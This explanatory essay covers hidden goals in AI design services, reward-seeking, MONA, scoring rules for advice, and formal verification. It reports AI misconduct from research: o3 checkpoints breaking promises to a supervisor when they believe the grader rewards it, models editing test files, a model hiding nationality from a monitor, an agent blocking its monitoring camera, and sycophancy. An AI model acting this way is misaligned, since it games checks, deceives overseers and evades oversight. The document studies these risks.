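Let $p_1$ be how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader likes it and the other party doesn't, and $p_2$ how often it uses that style when the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive result means the model follows the grader. The method needs an opposing party because, in early trials without one, models inferred that if one authority liked a style, the others probably did too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that as a test. To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but did worst on the model trained to please users.

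They applied it to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one long training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoints tended to follow the grader more than the early ones did, whichever party they set against it. When they set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the result changed comparatively little across checkpoints.

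A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.75 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

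The promise experiment used an agentic setting because the model needed a tool to break its promise. A similar test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, was also agentic. But the rise in following the grader was also very clear on short Python problems, where the model only writes a program in a single reply. The evidence for a rise was mixed on a set of more realistic agentic programming exercises. Confining a model to proposals would therefore not remove the tendency. A pump service trained this way couldn't use a forbidden tool, but it could still tailor its controller, and its explanation of the controller, to whatever it took to be grading them.

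Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On the short Python problems, learning to cheat had made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b much more sensitive to the grader's supposed taste in code, and the average gap between opposite beliefs rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15. The fictional documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them. A scaffold that locks the test files would prevent the editing but would not remove the broader tendency.

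This is a hidden goal in the sense that training produced it and nobody specified it. It is less clear that it is the kind Soares describes, which persists through obstacles and makes shutdown a threat. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning rejected the view that it was only seeking reward on the current task, and thought the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is".

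### Why varied training might make it worse

A design service has to handle many kinds of request, so its developers will want to train it on many kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

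Suppose a model goes through 1,000 training episodes. If they all involve insulin pumps, a trick that works only on pumps gets as much practice as a general habit of working out how the answer will be marked. If they are spread evenly over 500 devices, each device's trick gets two episodes of practice, while the general habit still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same amount.

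Like the argument about learned search, this one explains why training would favour something general. It doesn't by itself explain why training would favour reward-seeking over the general habit developers want, which is working out what the client needs and providing it. Training exercises both habits in every episode. Reward-seeking scores higher only where the grader rewards something the client wouldn't want, so the quality of the grading matters a great deal. But even perfect grading wouldn't remove reward-seeking, because the two habits would then earn the same score and training wouldn't favour either.

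### Models that don't show the effect

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that with a new model it is hard to tell whether the effect is really absent or the documents failed to instil the belief. But their own evidence of a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, so one failed replication still matters somewhat.

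EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested models on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. Practice on some exploits made them much better at finding others only if they were asked to cheat. OpenAI's gpt-oss models generalized to new exploits much more readily. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Whether exploiting a loophole becomes a general tendency seems to vary a lot between model families, and nobody has a good explanation of why.

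The best chess and Go programs of 2019 give a more basic reason to doubt that planning skill brings lasting aims. They combined a hand-written search with learned judgements of positions, and they planned better than any person but had no aim outside the game. Language models have much broader knowledge, but the o3 results are evidence against fixed preferences in them. The late checkpoint's choices about code and promises changed with what it believed the grader preferred. If anything stayed constant, it was the tendency to follow the grader, and even that varied with the type of task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, not as a trait it either has or lacks.

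*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" broadly enough to include a tendency to close brackets in code, so an AI can have motivations in this sense without having a coherent long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment in current systems as "still somewhat incoherent", but adds that this misalignment increasingly resembles a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation.

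Højmark and colleagues think their method could measure dispositions other than reward-seeking, so it might help detect a pump service that favours its own continued use. Researchers could vary what the model believes about which designs would keep it in use, and see whether its proposals change accordingly.

### Rewarding steps for their foreseen value

Rewarding a system for a reviewer's approval of each step might avoid part of the problem. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, developed this idea into a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

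Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. At step $i$, the system learns to choose the action that maximises

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's forecast:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

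Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

One of their experiments closely resembles a design service. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received programming problems in ordinary language, wrote test cases, and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, which made them easy to pass. Its measured reward rose while its score on separate, high-quality tests stayed low. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but it did much better on the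 high-quality tests. The same contrast appeared in a simulated loan review, where the model learned under ordinary training to encode an applicant's nationality so that a monitor missed it, and in a simple grid world, where a small system learned to block the camera monitoring it.

The pump service also helps write the standard by which others judge its work. If developers rewarded it for how well the finished controller met the specification, it could learn to steer clients towards specifications that are easy to meet, such as one that leaves out exercise after meals. Under MONA, developers could still score the controller on simulated patients, but they couldn't use that score to reward the earlier step of wording the specification. A reviewer would have to judge that step on its own merits. None of this requires the service to carry anything out, so the result should transfer to a system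 that only proposes, although the experiments were small and those with language models had only two steps.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, a system choosing a step has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step, for instance by flattering the overseer or making a poor requirement sound wise. A model that already has aims from earlier training might also still pursue them. In these respects MONA is weaker than consequence-invariant training, which would exclude rewards for approval altogether. MONA also fails if the overseer's approval depends on observed results, because the system is then rewarded for later outcomes through that approval.

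The main drawback of MONA is that the system won't learn a good strategy unless the overseer can recognise it as good beforehand. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer who rated moves by how valuable they looked in advance would have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues found that even noisy forecasts can work well, but they don't recommend the method for present systems, because they consider the risks it guards against still limited. A pump service might lose little, since tests on simulated patients at the final step can show that an unusual controller works, but a research programme with 20 dependent experiments might lose most of the benefit of a superhuman planner.

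### What the evidence supports for each kind of training

There is little sign that a service trained to predict text develops a new aim as it gets better at planning. The more plausible danger is that it picks up tendencies from human writers or from writing about AI, and these probably change with the prompt. But a service trained only to predict text may not design much better than the engineers it learned from.

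Rewarding approval step by step gives a system an incentive to please its reviewer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes systems that seek reward over a whole training episode from those that seek the return on a single action. If MONA produced a reward-seeker, it would more likely be the second kind, which has less reason to use one action to set up later ones. The MONA experiments measured behaviour, not motives, so this is an inference from the incentives.

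The strongest evidence of hidden goals comes from training that rewards finished results. It supports the claim that heavy training of this kind can make some models aim for high scores from their grader, including when they only write text. It doesn't yet show that the training gives models lasting aims about the outside world, and the results on Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 suggest that even reward-seeking isn't inevitable.

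A company buying a design service can't simply choose the safest of these training methods, because developers of leading models combine text prediction with rewards for approval and for results. A pump-design service built on such a model starts with any goals that earlier training produced, even if the company's own training rewards only a reviewer's approval.

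## Whether advice can be given without steering the client

A design service that only makes proposals affects the world through the people who accept them. Its model may bring goals from earlier training, but the company that runs it can still decide how to judge proposals. In a short chapter of his 2019 report, Drexler says developers can optimise advice either to produce a result or to produce a result given that the client accepts the advice. He argues that only the first approach rewards manipulation.

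### Two ways to score advice

Let $d$ be a plan, $m$ the message that presents it, and $V(d)$ the plan's value if the client carries it out. If a rejected plan is worth nothing, advice optimised for results maximises

$$P(\text{accept} \mid d, m)\; V(d)$$

while conditional advice maximises only

$$V(d \mid \text{accept})$$

Suppose the pump company asks how to prevent dangerous lows at night. Plan A replaces both the controller and the sensor. It would be worth 100, but has only a 40% chance of being accepted. Plan B updates the existing software. It would be worth 60 and has a 90% chance of being accepted. Plan B scores higher under the first rule, because $0.9 \times 60 = 54$ is more than $0.4 \times 100 = 40$. Plan A scores higher under the second rule, which compares 100 with 60.

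The first rule also rewards overselling. If the service plays down how long a new sensor takes to certify, and this raises A's chance of acceptance to 70%, A's score rises from 40 to 70 and A overtakes B. Under the second rule, the same deception doesn't raise A's score. Drexler's reason is that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, doesn't depend on how likely the action is.

Conditional advice could be useless if the service kept proposing plans nobody would adopt. Some of the company's reluctance may reflect real obstacles, such as a shortage of engineers, and these belong in $V$. For the rest, Drexler suggests the service offer several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. It would drop an option only if another was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The company would then see both plans, and nobody would have to reduce its preferences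 to a single number. The service could still influence the choice by how it ordered the list or shortened a long one.

The rule must also apply to how developers build the adviser. If they keep the version whose clients accept the most proposals, they put $P(\text{accept})$ back into the score at an earlier stage.

### Influence after acceptance

The second formula assumes that a plan has the same value however the service describes it. In practice the wording can change how people carry the plan out. A frightening account of sensor failures might make the company's engineers test plan A more thoroughly and raise its value from 100 to 110. The conditional rule would then reward the frightening account, even if it exaggerated. (In Yudkowsky's case of the sick client, the message alone did the harm.)

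A clear and accurate warning would also raise the plan's value, so developers can't simply forbid wording that affects results. They could score each plan as if the service presented it in a fixed, neutral format, and judge the explanation separately for accuracy. This would remove most of the reward for exaggeration, though a reviewer would still have to check accurate explanations for omissions.

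A vague plan leaves an adviser more room to influence the client. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without specifying a meal. A forecaster can push the diner towards a cheap dish by predicting a disappointing lunch. Describing the options in more detail reduces this influence, and Hudson proves that the search can still be practical. The client can repeatedly split the options in half and ask which half to keep, so a million detailed options take about 20 comparisons. A plan for a ten-year research programme leaves far more unspecified than a complete control program for a pump.

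### Forecasts that nobody can check

Conditional advice also requires an honest estimate of what each plan would achieve, but the company observes only the result of the plan it chooses. If it picks plan B, it will never learn whether the forecast for plan A was right.

Forecasters are usually encouraged to be honest with a proper scoring rule, under which they expect the highest score when they report their true beliefs. One such rule gives a score of $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that when a client uses one adviser's forecasts to choose the best-looking option, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make honesty the adviser's best policy in every case.

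Hudson retells their example, which fits the pump. Controller 1 has a 50% chance of passing a clinical trial and controller 2 has a 25% chance. If the adviser reports both honestly, the company picks controller 1 and the adviser's expected score is

$$0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$$

If the adviser instead claims that controller 1 has only a 20% chance, the company picks controller 2. The adviser's forecast for controller 2 was honest, so the expected score is

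$$0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75 \approx -0.56$$

The lie pays because controller 2's failure is easier to predict, and nobody will ever test the false forecast about controller 1.

This problem matters less for a design service than for most advisers, because the company can run every candidate on simulated patients and score all the forecasts against the results. It remains for questions the simulator can't cover, such as how real patients will use the pump or which research programme to fund.

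One solution is for the client to choose at random. Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues showed that an adviser has a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being selected. No pump company could agree to this, because it would occasionally have to build a dangerous controller.

Another approach is to give the adviser a share in the client's success. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a client who always follows the adviser's recommendation. They find that a scoring rule reliably produces the best recommendation only if it works like selling the adviser shares in the project. Such a rule can also reward an honest estimate of the project's expected value, but not of anything else about the outcome, such as the chance of a particular failure. Rewarding accuracy about those details would favour plans with predictable results,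 even when those results are bad.

Shares solve the incentive problem only by giving the adviser a stake in the outcome. If the client is free to refuse, an adviser with shares also gains by persuading the client to accept, which raises the issue in Drexler's first rule again. For shares to work, the client must also have a measure of success that captures everything that matters.

### Making advisers compete

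Hudson's solution is to use at least two advisers and pay each only for being more accurate than the others. With two, adviser 1 receives

$$S_1 = s(p_1) - s(p_2)$$

where $s$ is an ordinary proper scoring rule and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two forecasts for the option that the client picks. Adviser 2 receives the negative of this, so the scores always add up to zero. The client takes the more favourable forecast for each option and then picks the option that looks best.

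Suppose adviser 1 again claims that controller 1 has a 20% chance, while adviser 2 honestly says 50%. The company uses the 50% figure and picks controller 1. Before the subtraction, adviser 1's expected score is about $-0.92$ and adviser 2's is $-0.69$, so adviser 1 loses 0.22 by lying. An adviser who exaggerates by claiming that controller 2 has a 90% chance will get the company to pick it, but loses about 1.19 to an honest rival.

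An adviser no longer gains by steering the company towards an easily predicted option, because doing so makes the rival's forecast easier by the same amount. Hudson proves that whenever neither adviser can gain by changing its forecasts, the client picks the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. Another theorem shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentive by accident.

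The main theorem assumes that the advisers know the same facts and care only about their scores. Under these assumptions, honesty about the option the client chooses scores strictly better than lying, but lying about the other options may score just as well as honesty. If the client sometimes picks at random among the options it finds acceptable, honesty about all of those becomes strictly better, and the client never has to risk choosing a terrible one.

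Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated client with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best in the forecasts. The training deliberately let the forecaster learn from its effect on the client's choice. Without competition, the forecaster became the most accurate about whichever action the client chose, because it steered the client towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's results levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring, both kept improving.

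In a second experiment, Hudson began with a forecaster that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced the steering faster and by more than removing the reward for it did. This is encouraging, but the forecasters produced only probabilities. A language model can also influence a client through tone, emphasis and the choice of what to mention, and the zero-sum score doesn't measure any of those.

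Few developers would train a model through its effect on listeners as openly as this experiment did, but Hudson points out that steering could arise in less obvious ways. A model might have learned to search for high-scoring forecasts, or competition between companies might favour versions that steer. Bengio and colleagues avoid the scoring problem in another way, since consequence-invariant training never gives their Predictor a score that depends on the client's choice. Its forecast for a rejected plan could still be wrong by accident, and no later result would reveal the error.

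### Predictions that change their own outcome

A forecast can also affect what it predicts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that predicts share prices for people who trade on its answers. If it predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls. Everyone might prefer a rise, but each person who hears the forecast is better off selling.

More than one answer can be self-consistent, meaning that it becomes accurate once people hear it and react. Suppose that if the pump service gives a new controller a 60% chance of commercial success, investors support it and it succeeds 60% of the time. If the service says 1%, they stay away and it succeeds 1% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, the first answer has an expected score of about $-0.67$ and the second a better one of about $-0.06$, so a system that selected its answers for accuracy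 would predict failure and thereby cause it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a system would push the world towards predictable states, which are often bad. They add that a client who rejects forecasts of obvious disasters only gives the system an incentive to find predictable futures that look good.

The best-scoring answer need not even be self-consistent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where exactly one self-consistent forecast exists and a different forecast scores better. For a simple case, suppose the chance that hospitals adopt the pump is 30% plus half of whatever probability $p$ the service announces. The only self-consistent forecast is 60%. Under a squared-error penalty, the expected penalty is

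$$(0.3 + 0.5p)(1-p)^2 + (0.7 - 0.5p)\,p^2 = 0.3 - 0.1p$$

The penalty is lowest at $p = 1$. A service that minimised it would announce that adoption was certain, which would raise the true chance to only 80%. Its forecast would be false and would also have promoted the pump.

Sometimes no answer stays accurate once people act on it. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the forecast is 90%, these patients get the care and their risk falls to 20%. If the forecast is 20%, they don't get it and their risk is 90%. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which is too low to trigger the care, so 90% of these patients die.

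Bengio and colleagues assign such choices to the scaffold. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and the scaffold chooses among the self-consistent announcements by explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the safest. If no announcement is self-consistent, they suggest using the one that comes closest. In the intensive-care case that would again be 70%. Engineers could at least read the rule and object to it. They would do better to ask for the risk with and without extra care, so that the forecast no longer depends on how the hospital responds to it.

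Warnings are awkward for any system that seeks accuracy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false, because they intend to act on them. If the pump service warns that a valve will jam and the engineers replace the valve, a simple accuracy score would count the warning as an error.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

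Armstrong and O'Rourke propose to break the link between an answer's effects and its reward. Their counterfactual oracle answers every question, but on a small random share of occasions a machine hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. On all other occasions the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

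$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the true value, $S$ is a proper scoring rule, and $I_E$ is 1 if the machine hid the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle can't gain from influencing readers, since it earns something only when it has none. Its best answer is the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the answer.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can be wrong once people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because publishing a forecast changed the profit it was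 predicting.

If readers can't affect the outcome, as with how fast a glucose sensor drifts with age, a prediction of what happens when the answer stays hidden also holds when people read it. The design is less suited to asking whether a new controller works, because someone has to build and test the controller whenever the answer stays hidden. While the answer is hidden, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could predict that people will read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, because the oracle learns from only one answer in a hundred if the machine hides one in a hundred.

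The pump search already works in a similar way, since the simulator's scores don't depend on the engineers' reactions. The conversations about the specification and the final explanation have no such automatic scoring, and they are where persuasion would occur.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits what the oracle can say. If the company allows only a five-bit answer, the oracle can pick one of 32 controllers that engineers have already screened, but it can't argue for its choice. The oracle could still make a prediction come true just by naming an option, so the company should ask only questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle replies. The company would also lose the explanation that makes a design service useful.

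*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the hidden answers exist only in the oracle's model of the world, so nobody has to throw real answers away. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this can be achieved with a language model by asking it to assume that nobody reads its output. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. Other AI systems might also predict the hidden answer and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the imagined world would probably have to contain no powerful AI, which would make it a poor guide to many questions about the real world.

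### Flattery, persuasion and guessing

Developers of deployed systems generally don't use these methods. They train models partly on people's approval, which resembles the first of Drexler's rules. Researchers have begun to measure the results.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people responding to the same personal dilemmas. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. In one case The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

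The researchers then ran three experiments with about 2,400 participants, who received either flattering or more critical replies about a conflict with another person. The Decoder reports that a single flattering reply made people less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right. Yet they rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to use that model again. "Dependence" here means a stated intention, not use observed over months, and the experiments tested personal conflicts rather than engineering decisions. But if engineers have similar tastes, a pump service tuned on their ratings would learn to praise the specifications they brought to it.

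Other experiments measured deliberate persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Further training for persuasiveness increased the models' effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive mostly worked by increasing the number of factual claims they made, and also made those claims less accurate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that a short conversation moved opponents of a candidate by about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States, and by about 10 in Canada and Poland.

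These models had instructions to persuade, so the experiments don't show that a service asked for neutral advice would do the same. They do suggest how a service optimised to get its proposals accepted would behave. Engineers also tend to find a proposal more convincing if it contains many specific facts, and they may not have time to check them all.

A service that isn't trying to persuade its client can still mislead them by guessing. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, and in autumn 2026 it found large differences between leading models. Suppose a pump specification raised 200 factual questions that a model couldn't answer. A model that guessed on half would put 100 false statements into the company's files, while one that guessed on 5% would put in ten.

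Scoring also affects how often a model guesses. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only raise the model's score. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. The large differences between models suggest that developers have a good deal of control over guessing, although a model that guesses less doesn't necessarily know more.

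Whether they use that control depends partly on what clients buy. Drexler concedes that if developers compete and measure success by demand, the incentives become "perverse", because the most appealing advice will often be harmful. He expects people to use AI to deceive on a large scale for profit and power, and thinks effective countermeasures will also need AI that can influence large audiences. In the flattery experiments, participants preferred the replies that made them behave worse, which supports his concern about demand. A pump company could resist this pressure by choosing its design service based on how earlier controllers performed in trials, regardless of how much its engineers enjoyed the conversations, but a person asking for everyday advice usually has no trial results to go by.

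## Whether people can check a design they could not have produced

A design service with no goals of its own can still propose a dangerous design, because creative search favours candidates that the evaluator overrates. The client then has to check something that nobody at the company could have designed, which is much easier for some designs than for others.

### How search selects for errors

Suppose the simulator's score $S$ for a pump controller is the controller's true value $V$ plus an error $\varepsilon$:

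$$S = V + \varepsilon$$

Suppose also that $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulator is then right on average about controllers in general, but it overrates the winner. Because value and error vary equally, error makes up half of any given score on average. If $m_n$ is the expected highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected error in the score of the best of $n$ candidates is

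$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Since $m_n$ is about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 4.86 for a million, the simulator overestimates the top-scoring candidate by about 2.3 standard deviations when there are 1,000 candidates and by about 3.4 when there are a million.

The company still benefits from the longer search, because the winner's true value also rises from 2.3 to 3.4, although that is only half its score. A more accurate simulator would help more. If the errors were half as large, the best of 1,000 candidates would have a true value of about 2.9, and its score would be only 0.7 too high. With the original simulator, the service would have to search about 30,000 candidates to reach 2.9.

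This fairly reassuring result depends on extreme errors being as rare as they are in a bell curve. Suppose instead that one controller in 10,000 triggers a bug in the simulator that adds 10 points to its score. A search of 1,000 controllers has about a 10% chance of including one. A search of a million will include about 100, and one of them will almost certainly score highest, with an expected true value of only about 1.8. So the longer search usually gives the company a worse controller than the shorter one. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved a general version of this in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). If the errors have heavy enough tails (huge errors are not very rare) and the true values don't, then candidates with extremely high scores are on average no better than candidates picked at random.

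The simplest protection is to test the winner again on a second simulator that makes different mistakes. In the bell-curve case, the best of a million designs scores about 6.9 on the first simulator and would score about 3.4, its true value, on the second. But if the company sends a thousand finalists to the second simulator and keeps the best, the second simulator becomes part of the search, and its errors also affect which design wins. Two simulators based on the same textbook account of glucose may also share their worst mistakes.

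### A borrowed radio signal and a faulty speed test

Researchers who evolved electronic circuits had run into this problem by 2002, when Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary search for a transistor circuit that would oscillate at a steady rate. Some of the highest-scoring circuits did not oscillate by themselves. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The test sampled the output only briefly, and the amplified signal was steady enough over that time to score well.

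Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had a similar experience with software in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write programs for graphics chips, and an evolutionary search kept the fastest programs that passed a correctness check. The company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that one program listed as 150 times faster than the standard version was about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that the search had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

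A search can exploit similar flaws in an insulin pump simulator. If the simulator records blood sugar every five minutes, for instance, the search may favour controllers whose worst dips fall between recordings.

A system that can explore its environment has still more ways to score well. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, gave AI systems simulated worlds with invented laws of nature and asked them to discover the laws by experiment. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that the systems sometimes tried to read the logs of earlier attempts when these were visible. The researchers considered this reasonable, because old logs are useful evidence, but it spoiled the test until they isolated the runs.

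### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Formal verification replaces the score with a computer-checkable proof that a design has a stated property in every case. Finding such a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

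The largest demonstration so far comes from pure mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude, and it took up 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs of this kind. Nobody could read that much. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof anyway, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They made four checks:

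1. The statement is correct. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit the proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

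The proof was quick to check for its size. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 separate modules, and one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. But the day after the certification, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody had yet understood the proof. That is a serious loss for a mathematician, but a pump company mostly needs to know that the property holds.

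A checker is software, so a search could exploit its errors as well. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such errors during 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI agent would exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to, but built a new checker to deal with the problem. The checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The Lean community used it on the Riemann proof, and ran the checks on an inert copy that malicious code in the original could not affect.

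That leaves the statement itself, which people still have to read. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. It says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. An expert would notice this at once. Longer statements are harder. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that proof is about. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't even state the paper's main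 theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

A computer program is already close to a mathematical object, so software is the most natural kind of engineering to verify in this way. Until recently, verifying it took too much work for nearly everyone. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, correctly stated, in 11 days. Progress on software was just as fast. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports that the best model tested on a verified programming benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini, completed only 3.6% of the proofs on its first attempt.

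In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. The researchers turned the existing fuzz tests into theorems for Claude to prove.

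EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume each program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on mathematical models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude patched some libraries along the way and could not prove every target.

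Within those limits, the result is much stronger than any amount of fuzzing could provide, because fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The limits are also changing. RISC-V processors are less common than x86 processors, which are harder to model, but a week later *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program.

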